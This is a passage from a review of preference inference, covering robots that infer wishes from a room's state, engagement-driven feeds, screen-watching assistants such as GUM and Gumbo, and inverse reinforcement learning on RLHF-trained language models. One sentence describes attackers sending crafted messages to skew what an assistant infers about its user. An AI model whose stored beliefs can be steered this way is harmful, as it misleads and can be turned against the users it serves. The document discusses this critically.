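The number λ sets how much weight the stated task gets. The stated task and the inferred reward often conflict, because people usually give a robot a task when they want something to change. If the owner's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, even if she has asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer a robot that notices such conflicts and asks her about them.

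### Vases, trains and apples

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where they had chosen the owner's true reward, so they could check whether the robot did what she wanted. They compared it with a robot that pursued only the stated task and with two kinds of cautious robot. One lost reward for any change to the room's features. The other lost reward for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, a measure called relative reachability.

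| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collecting apples, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, full task stated | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
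| Train needs batteries, task partly stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the owner's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to stop it moving, because the train's location was one of the features. In the apple test, the basket held two apples that hadn't been there at the start. The RLSP robot inferred that the owner wanted apples in the basket and went on picking them, while both cautious robots left the trees alone.

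In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that the owner wanted a running train and also that she disliked batteries, because someone who uses up a battery looks almost the same as someone who wants to get rid of it. The robot still behaved correctly, but the second inference could lead to mistakes in a house where someone keeps spare batteries.

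RLSP failed when the vase was far from any sensible route the owner could have taken, as in the side-door case in the table above. She was unlikely to have broken it anyway, so its being intact was almost no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The cautious robots avoided the vase because their penalties don't depend on what the owner did.

These are good demonstrations of how the method works, but the researchers designed each test to bring out a particular property. They also tuned λ for every method against the true reward, which a robot in a real house would not have.

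### How long, and starting from what

RLSP requires an assumption about how long the owner has been acting. If the assumed period is too long, RLSP still learns what to leave alone. If it covers only one or two actions when there were many more, RLSP learns little, because so few actions could have served many different goals. In the invented example, if the owner always uses the main door, the posterior probability that she wants the vase intact is 0.69 after one crossing, 0.90 after two and above 0.99 after ten.

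But assuming too long a period makes RLSP worse at learning what she wants done. Someone who picked two apples in an afternoon may like apples, while someone who picked two in a year probably doesn't care much about them.

The algorithm also needs information about the room's earlier state. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests, treating every starting state as equally likely. RLSP then gave apples a smaller positive weight, since some might already have been in the basket, but it still picked them.

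RLSP sometimes did better without being given the starting state. When it was given the owner's starting position, it assigned carpets a small positive reward, only because the likely routes crossed them. That mistake disappeared when more starting points were possible. The robot also began to avoid the distant vase, because some of the new routes passed it. Shah and colleagues caution that RLSP may be this robust only in their small grids.

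### Deep RLSP

The original algorithm needs a list of every state, a complete model of how actions change the world, and features written by hand. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced much of this with neural networks, though their algorithm, Deep RLSP, still needs a simulator. One network learns features by compressing descriptions of states. Another predicts which action led to a given state, and a third predicts what the state was before that action.

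Deep RLSP simulates a possible past backward from the observed state, then simulates forward from the start of that past using its current estimate of the reward. It raises the weight of features more common in the backward simulation and lowers the weight of those more common in the forward one. If the current estimate rewards broken vases, the forward simulation will break the vase. The backward simulation starts from an intact vase, so the weight on broken vases goes down. The researchers began with pasts one step long and lengthened them gradually because the networks' errors build up.

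They tested the method on simulated bodies in a physics engine. The observed states came from a program trained on the true reward, not from a person. The table shows the average true reward each method earned when given a single state. GAIL, an existing imitation method, was also given the action taken in that state and the state that followed. The shortcut skips the simulations and rewards the agent for staying in states similar to the observed one.

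| Task | Program trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Shortcut | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Getting a cheetah to run at all from one state is impressive, but the shortcut was clearly better at running backwards and had higher averages at running forwards and hopping. The state includes joint speeds, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already contains most of what the agent needs to copy.

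Simulating the past helped more with an unusual skill, in which the cheetah moves slowly on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned this fairly well from one state, while the shortcut produced nothing like it. Lindner and colleagues judged this by watching videos, though, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

### Cookie crumbs

People also draw conclusions about someone they never saw. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 people 23 drawings of a room with up to three doors, three possible destinations and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants rated where the person who dropped the crumbs had been going and, if there was more than one door, where they had come in.

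The researchers' model has nearly the same structure as RLSP. It sums over the paths that pass through the crumbs and gives more weight to efficient ones. The crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere along a path, so a long path is less likely than a short one to leave them in any particular square.

The model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.94. A statistical model that used the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and destinations had a correlation of 0.49. In a second version, 160 people also learned which doors or destinations the person had chosen on nine earlier visits, and the correlation was 0.91.

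Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The share of drawn paths that used each door or destination correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings. This shows that people can reconstruct paths that fit their other judgements, but not that they do so when nobody asks. In a final experiment, people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been there. The correlation with the model fell to 0.76, and the 95% interval was wide (0.43 to 0.91) because there were only 15 rooms.

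Lopez-Brau and colleagues mention richer inferences, such as taking a chewed pencil as a sign of anxiety, but their model can't yet make them. They also told participants that someone had been in the room and had walked directly to one destination. In a real room, an observer has to work out whether anyone was involved.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review evidence that people, even infants, associate order with an agent. Adults stop making this association, or even reverse it, when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Children can also judge from a picture of open and closed drawers whether someone knew where to look.

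### One snapshot, ten samples

The crumb model is slow because it simulates whole journeys and discards any that miss the crumbs. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, report that it used more than 300,000 simulated paths per destination, even on a grid of 7 by 7 squares. They borrowed a solution from computer graphics, where a program can draw a scene by following light backwards from the camera, so that it doesn't waste time on rays that never reach the camera. Their algorithm starts from where the person is now and traces one path backwards to a possible starting point and another forwards to a possible goal.

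Unlike RLSP, it doesn't assume a fixed length of time, and it can start from someone who is only partway through a task. In one test, a fire alarm interrupts someone who is spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the observer has to infer the word and which blocks the person has touched. Chandra and colleagues collected judgements from 200 people for each kind of scene, and these correlated strongly with the model's.

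They describe the algorithm as up to 30,000 times more efficient, because it needs only 10 samples per goal. That comparison is generous, since the old method also came close to the final answer with 10 samples on the simple grid with two doors. Its average error there was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for the new method. The gain was much larger for the blocks, where the error fell from 0.99 to 0.36, but an error of 0.36 means 10 samples aren't always enough.

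The algorithm also inferred, from a single snapshot of the student in the food-truck experiments heading back towards the Korean truck, that he had seen the Lebanese truck behind the building and that he liked Mexican food best. Chandra and colleagues didn't collect human judgements for this example.

### Neglect, constraint and other people

A room's state is good evidence of a preference only if somebody changed it on purpose, or could have changed it and chose not to. If the vase is bolted to the floor, it will be intact whatever the owner wants, so all three posteriors in the example stay at 0.33.

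Neglect is harder to detect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that leaves his other commitments out of its planner will conclude that he doesn't mind the mess. It could allow for them by giving cleaning a higher penalty in the planner, but then the mess would fit almost any preference about tidiness, and the robot would have to ask him.

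Most homes also have more than one occupant, but RLSP and Deep RLSP treat the state of the room as the work of a single person. If one flatmate steps around a vase only because the other loves it, the robot will correctly leave the vase alone but attribute the preference to the wrong person. People also have preferences that nobody had to act on. They want the air to contain oxygen, but as Shah and colleagues point out, no one arranged the atmosphere that way, so RLSP wouldn't infer this preference.

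I think these problems matter less when the robot is learning what to leave alone. A robot that wrongly avoids a vase takes a slightly longer route, but one that wrongly infers a task might spend the afternoon picking apples when its owner had asked for something else. Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should act on inferred tasks.

### Robots that read shelves

Recent household robots use language models to interpret arrangements of objects, usually without simulating how the objects got there. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), 72 people each made six arrangements of household objects in pictures of places such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The researchers then removed objects from one arrangement and tested whether a model could put them back where that person had placed them.

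Their system, which uses GPT-4, received the other five arrangements and whatever remained of the sixth, and placed 59% of the objects correctly. A system that received only one earlier arrangement placed 44% correctly. One that received only the current scene placed 37% correctly, or 31% in unfamiliar kinds of environment, but it was also a smaller network without a language model, so the gap isn't due only to the missing history. Still, the results suggest that a single snapshot is a weak guide to how a particular person organises things.

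This is a better check than most in this field, because the answers came from the people whose preferences the system was inferring. But it counts a placement as wrong even if the person would have been happy with it. The 108 other people who judged the results tolerated most variations. The system was also sensitive to accidents, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. RLSP would at least allow for the mug being there by mistake, because its planner sometimes makes random errors.

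*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) takes a more interpretable approach. It describes people's arrangements with four factors (spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense) and builds them into a planner. The system in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) uses camera images from a robot in a real living room to decide whether the robot should clean, wait or return to its dock.

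In *OMAR*, Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that puts unfamiliar groceries on a shelf. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives a description of the objects already there, infers how the shelf is organised and suggests where the new object belongs. On simulated shelves several rows deep, the system's placements scored 63% for how well objects matched their neighbours, compared with 53% for a method that considered only whether the object would physically fit.

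The score measures whether neighbouring objects have similar contents and packaging, whether they are edible, and which way up they are. A computer program filled the simulated shelves, so there was no owner whose wishes the robot could get right or wrong. In a real kitchen, someone unpacking in a hurry might leave tins next to the bleach, and the same robot might then add another tin there.

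## Clicks and screen recordings: what software infers about its users

A robot that adds a tin to the shelf with the bleach mistakes an accident for a preference, and a party host can make a similar mistake about potato chips. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of chips without really deciding to. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest is hoping that somebody will move it out of reach, so refilling the salad would be much safer.

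Companies that run social media sites record what people click on and how long they stay, infer what they want, and use this to choose what to show next. That choice affects the behaviour they record afterwards, so a wrong inference can produce more of the evidence that seemed to support it.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it, so she never runs out of milk. But she can't stop eating Doritos once a bag is open, so she used to keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry gradually replaces them with large bags, because she finishes those too. It predicts very accurately what she will eat, but she eats more Doritos than she wants to. The manufacturer gains nothing from this, since it makes its money by selling pantries and needs owners to recommend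 them.

An inversion problem arises when someone's goal depends on a mental state that their data don't measure directly. They have to infer the mental state from behaviour, which requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to return, but to convert that time into a distance they need to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. More echoes wouldn't give them that knowledge, just as more records of empty bags wouldn't show which ones the owner regrets.

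Inverse planning is an inversion in this sense, with a model of planning in place of the physics. *The Inversion Problem* argues that commercial systems usually skip this step and treat good predictions of behaviour as knowledge of preferences. It also says that no formal methods yet combine psychology and machine learning to solve such problems. That is slightly too strong, because Evans and colleagues' model of the walk past the doughnut shop does this on a small scale. However, that model covers one person's choice of lunch, which is a much smaller problem than inferring what millions of people want from a feed.

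Correcting for even one bias in how people click can help software infer what they want. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page, even when a better result is further down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eyes. Engineers then improved search rankings by correcting for it, without needing to know anything else about what the searchers were thinking.

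The paper's main evidence of harm comes from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. For white users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse was true for Black users. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure made people's choices more biased. These results suggest that the feed had learned from quick reactions that users wouldn't have endorsed.

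### When more engagement means more benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model makes the party host's problem precise. It divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The platform's only goal is to benefit the reflective self, but it can't observe that benefit. It observes engagement, measured as the number of items the user views in a visit.

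Four numbers describe the situation. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self finds an item irresistible with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. When that happens, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

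benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of these on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. The second term covers the items the user views after that, because the impulsive self keeps going. There are p/(1 − p) of these, each wasting time worth W. If the total benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't visit, much as Beth avoided the doughnut shop.

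The table gives some invented examples, with W set to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Almost impossible to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0, as the user stays away | 0 |
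| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

A visit of ten items can be worth 10, 2 or nothing to the user, and the platform can't tell which from the length of the visit. If the platform keeps making the feed more tempting, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. This resembles the behavior of heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

Temptation isn't always bad in the model. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit rises from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5. It then falls back to 5 when p is 0.75 and is negative by 0.9. A platform that removed everything tempting would leave this user slightly worse off than one that kept some of it.

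Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most engagement differs from the one with the most benefit, the more engaging feed must either be more tempting or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos that could be replaced by one short video. They also prove that maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing benefit if nothing on the platform is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable.

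A platform could use surveys to find out which situation it is in. If people say they wanted to view five items but viewed eight, the three extra items imply that p is about 0.75. The platform could also check whether people are more satisfied after longer visits. But it shouldn't aim only to minimize the time people regret, because that time is also zero when nobody visits.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, so Filan's objection about cake applies to the chips too. *The Inversion Problem* similarly defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and admits that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

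### Asking people about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 test of how far engagement and stated preferences differ on Twitter. The researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

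Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

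Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. In the Facebook audit, ranking by stated preferences had instead increased contact between groups. The researchers suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, unlike the racial and religious biases in the audit. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have included few civil tweets from the other side.

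A feed can also change the preferences it is supposed to reflect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Someone comparing clicks before and after the switch might have concluded that the later clicks revealed more about users' fixed tastes, when the feed had partly changed those tastes.

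Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied broader values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. They recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and compared each person's stated values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature, with the values that a language model trained on human judgements identified in posts. The values in posts from the accounts people followed correlated with their own at 0.30. The values that the algorithm favoured when it chose among those posts correlated with their own at −0.15. So people tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick posts from those accounts that fit their values less well.

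The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. One possible explanation is the way the algorithm treats replies. The posts people liked or reposted fit their values fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to didn't (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. In code the company published in 2023, a predicted reply can get up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In terms of inverse planning, the algorithm models the user as a planner who replies to posts they value, but some users reply to posts they object to.

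This account is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch. Their data on individual behavior cover only 149 people and 961 likes, reposts and replies, and fewer than 7% of these were replies.

Stated preferences can also be unreliable. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with less reliable posts. They left out four people who showed no such gap, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common it is. To reduce the pressure on participants to make themselves look good, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person. Participants emphasized accuracy and diversity but kept some posts for entertainment. However, people may be stricter about what someone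 else should read than about what they want to read themselves.

The way people are asked what they want also affects whether they prefer the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, 29% preferred a baseline feed, and 23% had no preference. With a structured manual method of stating preferences, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% preferred the baseline. So a platform that wanted to rely on stated preferences would need to do more than add a settings page.

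### Turning computer use into sentences

A social media site records only what people do on that site. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can learn from almost anything on a computer, including emails, notifications and screenshots. It stores its conclusions as sentences about the user, such as "User is learning to play guitar", each with a confidence score. The user can read, correct or delete these sentences, which would be much harder to do with the feature weights in a model of taxi drivers.

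The system, called a General User Model or GUM, works in three steps. In the first, Propose, a language model explains what an observation suggests about the user, writes a statement, and gives it a confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date. In the second, Retrieve, the system searches for earlier statements on the same subject and gives more weight to recent ones. In the third, Revise, a language model uses the old and new evidence to rewrite the statements and update their confidences.

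For example, screenshots showed one of the researchers switching between a draft paper and a video about ice cream. GUM generated the statement that he periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. He later messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting, which led to another statement with the same confidence. GUM combined the two into the statement that he was regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, with a confidence of 10.

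Shaikh and colleagues describe this process as loosely Bayesian, but GUM doesn't calculate a likelihood. If each observation alone had raised the probability that he was regularly distracted from 50% to 60%, and the two were independent, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of 69%. The language model's higher figure may have been justified, since its input also included the details of both observations. But the model generates its confidence number along with the text, so researchers have to check how often statements with a given confidence are true.

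In the first test, eighteen people each let a GUM process their last 200 emails, then judged 30 statements about themselves, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. About 76% of the full system's statements were accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The simpler versions were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%, so retrieving and revising statements made little difference to accuracy. But participants preferred the full system's statements when comparing them directly.

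Accuracy was measured across every kind of statement, from being a frequent traveller to valuing privacy, so it doesn't show how well GUM infers preferences in particular. A statement can also be accurate without being very useful. For example, GUM inferred that one participant who sometimes ordered food for delivery valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. Without an estimate of how much, the statement can't be used to predict what the person would do if the delivery fee doubled.

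The evidence on confidence is weaker than the perfect score at the highest confidence level suggests. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence, rescaled to 0–1, and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. GUM scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version without retrieval. But a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, so GUM's confidences were barely more informative than its overall accuracy.

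### Five days with an assistant

Shaikh's team also built an assistant called Gumbo, which uses screenshots to build a GUM and then offers help without being asked. It decides whether to show a suggestion by comparing the expected benefit with the expected harm of interrupting. Suppose showing a useful suggestion has a value of 5, showing an unwanted one has a value of -2, and withholding a useful one has a value of -1. Gumbo should then show any suggestion with more than a 1 in 4 chance of being useful. In practice, a language model estimates these values from what the GUM has inferred about the user.

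Five people used Gumbo for five days. It only observed them on the first day, then made suggestions on the other four. The participants judged 79% of the sampled statements about them accurate, but the Brier score, which measures how far confidence is from the truth (lower is better), was 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 Gumbo would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from low confidence in true statements. This is safer than high confidence in false ones, but it would still make Gumbo's confidence a poor guide to when it should act.

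Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Gumbo helped one of them plan a move, using the budget and moving date it had seen in conversations with a roommate. Another enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for a honeymoon and left the planning to them. About a fifth of the suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Two participants asked to keep using the system. All five participants knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, and one said they would never have installed it otherwise.

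GUM's breadth makes it useful but also intrusive. Before GUM stores an observation, a privacy filter checks what is being disclosed, about whom and to whom, and whether the user would expect this. The filter draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. In the email test, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One was surprised to see friends' names. During the Gumbo trial, another participant was uncomfortable that the system had saved inferences about sensitive topics. The filter had allowed them because the participant had already discussed those topics with others.

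In a different kind of error, GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's own interests and gave the resulting statement fairly high confidence. Receiving an email isn't an action by the recipient, so no planner should treat it as a choice, though opening, answering or deleting it might be one. Attackers could exploit this mistake by sending messages designed to change what an assistant infers about its user.

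Shaikh and colleagues recommend that people keep their GUM on their own computer or a private server. That would reduce the risk of a company using it for advertising or surveillance, but it wouldn't protect the roommate, who hadn't agreed to have the conversation analysed.

### From actions to motives

GUM can record that a student uses AI to finish homework, and an assistant might then offer to finish more of it. But the student may want to understand the subject and have too little time. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer such motives from screenshots of ordinary computer use.

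Their system first describes what a person does each day. A language model then groups these observations and proposes a motive for each group, looking especially for repeated patterns and for actions that seem to conflict. Finally, it groups the motives from different days in the same way. The same observation can support several motives. For example, a lot of administrative work may suggest that someone takes on too much if they also volunteered for extra duties, or that they are procrastinating if they left more important work unfinished. The researchers call the resulting network a lattice.

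In the first test, nine people rated statements about themselves from the lattice and from GUM on a scale from −3 to 3, giving 174 ratings in total. They rated statements for accuracy and for depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who they were, beyond what they did.

| | Behaviour latticing | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth was large and clear. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the paper concludes that latticing adds depth without sacrificing accuracy. But with only nine people, the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy, and the researchers expected some loss because the lattice interprets behaviour instead of just reporting it.

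The second test used an assistant called Dawn, which draws on the lattice to suggest actions. Twelve other people let it record their screens for at least four days, then rated 140 suggestions across 35 tasks. Half the suggestions came from Dawn and half from an assistant that knew only about the task. For a report on AI and social media, the other assistant offered to write an outline. Dawn had inferred that the user switched between apps when work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small steps with scheduled breaks.

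On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Dawn's suggestions higher than the other assistant's for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 compared with 3.84), and rated both assistants 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is some evidence that the inferred motives were right, since advice based on the wrong motive should usually fit less well. However, small steps and regular breaks would suit many people with a report to write, whatever their reasons for switching apps.

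### Does agreement validate a motive?

Some participants found the lattice's statements uncannily good. One said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion, and another said reading them was like looking in a mirror. Reactions like these are hard to interpret because people readily recognize themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported that students who had all received the same personality description rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average. Several people in the GUM studies compared its statements to an online personality test.

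A motive such as "you plan more than you carry out" could score high for both accuracy and depth in this way. Researchers could check for this by mixing in statements written about other participants, without saying which were which. If people rated those nearly as highly, their agreement would be weak evidence that the system had understood them.

Even a statement that fits only one person can give the wrong reason for what they do. The lattice inferred that one participant used constant preparation to put off intellectually difficult work. She accepted this, but she might simply like to be well prepared. If she is avoiding difficulty, she should prepare less when the work is easy, whereas difficulty should matter less if she likes being prepared. Her behaviour in the following weeks could help separate these explanations, as the fence by the river did for the commuter. That would be a form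 of held-out prediction, and the evidence wouldn't depend on her opinion of the statement.

A user's disagreement doesn't prove an inference wrong either, but it can reveal context that the screen leaves out. One participant said the statements described who she was during spring break, when the system observed her, and not who she usually was. Others might have been following a script at work, in which case their actions would reveal little about their own wishes.

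Another participant disputed a value judgment more than a fact. The lattice listed the time he spent cooking with friends as conflicting with his research, and implied that this was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that he should cook less. Calling the cooking a distraction requires a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, that his research matters more. The language model's output relied on that assumption, which he rejected. His answer is better evidence on this point than the screenshots, because the question is partly which activities he endorses.

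### A structure of values, or standards for a role

Both assistants have to act in situations they haven't seen the user face. For example, if the pantry owner buys small bags to limit how much she eats, she probably wouldn't want a large tub of ice cream in the freezer, and she might want a video site to stop after each episode. Working out what a few observed values imply for new situations is called the value generalization problem.

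One argument that machines could work out what people want is that values have a rational structure. People want some things for the sake of others, and usually try to make their aims fit together. A machine that understood this structure could learn a lot from a single act done for a reason, because the same reason would apply elsewhere. Inverse planning already relies on links between what people want and what they do, and this argument adds links among the things they want. Those links would explain how a good friend can choose a suitable present after seeing only a small part of someone's life.

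*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. A ranking of options leaves out the content of the values behind it, and people may hold values they can't compare on a common scale. The paper also disputes that rational agents must act as if maximizing a single number, and notes that this theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

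The pantry example partly supports this criticism. The owner might buy small bags to protect her health, to save money or to avoid waste, and each reason would lead to different choices elsewhere. A record that she prefers small bags to large ones doesn't show which reason she had. But this also follows from the argument from rational structure, which depends on finding the reason behind the act. The two views differ more over cases where someone's reasons conflict. If health and pleasure have no common scale, there may be no correct answer for the machine to infer from the rest of her behaviour.

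Standards for a role are most useful when people other than the user are involved. Even a perfect model of the Gumbo user's preferences wouldn't settle whether the assistant should analyse the roommate's messages. A feed that gave Twitter users what they said they wanted might hide most posts from their political opponents, and whether it should depends on what a feed is for.

But an assistant still has to infer preferences to follow the standards. A good assistant should leave people the parts of a task they enjoy, and Gumbo could do that with the honeymoon only because it had inferred that the participant liked planning trips.

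## Language models and other artificial agents as the ones observed

People readily attribute goals to a machine when they watch it learn. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake in a simple computer game. The program used reinforcement learning, so it tried different moves and gradually came to choose the ones that led to more reward. Observers thought it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward included no term for safety.

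An observer can easily mistake a program that avoids danger only to reach its goal for one that values safety for its own sake. Suppose a program crossing a frozen lake gets a reward only at the exit. Falling through a hole in the ice ends the attempt, so the program will learn to keep away from holes, and its path will look much like that of a program that values safety itself. An observer could tell the two apart only on a map with a shortcut worth a small risk.

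In a second study, 34 people watched a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. Their ratings of how much the robots had learned followed the real learning curves. But although they had already read about each robot's objectives and rewards, one participant answered that the arm wanted to "safely place it across the table for the patient". Its reward depended only on how close the box was to a target and whether it arrived. The questions encouraged such answers, since they were about the robots' goals, and people in the earlier interviews had been asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". Still, people seem better at noticing that a machine is improving than at identifying what it is learning to do.

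Hilpert and colleagues could spot these mistakes because they knew the rewards.

### Recovering a reward the researchers already know

Many language models also learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers can use an IRL method to infer a reward from the language model's answers, without using the reward model, and then compare the inferred reward with the reward model.

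In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from the outputs of two small models that they had trained to write less toxic text. They paired non-toxic outputs from after the training with toxic ones from before it, and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher by a clear margin. The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers had chosen pairs that differed in toxicity, so the method had little else to find. The fitting also produced several rewards that classified sentences about equally well, some mainly by penalising toxic text and others mainly by rewarding non-toxic text.

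Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers to the same prompts before and after RLHF. They build on maximum entropy IRL, the method behind the taxi study, and assume that training changes the probability of each answer like this:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × reward)

Say a model apologised at the start of 10% of its replies before training and 50% afterwards. An observer who saw only the trained model would conclude that apologising and replying directly were equally rewarding. But apologies became 5 times as likely and direct replies about half as likely, so the odds of an apology rose by a factor of 9. With β = 1, the training reward must have favoured apologies by ln(9), or about 2.2. The earlier model is rather like the commuter's habits, because it explains part of the behaviour independently of the reward.

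Beigi and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, that they had trained with five known reward models. The inferred rewards ranked answers much as the true ones did, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed with them on which of two answers was better for 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then took the model from before this training and trained it on the inferred reward. When GPT-4 compared the result with the model they were reproducing, it preferred the reproduction 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

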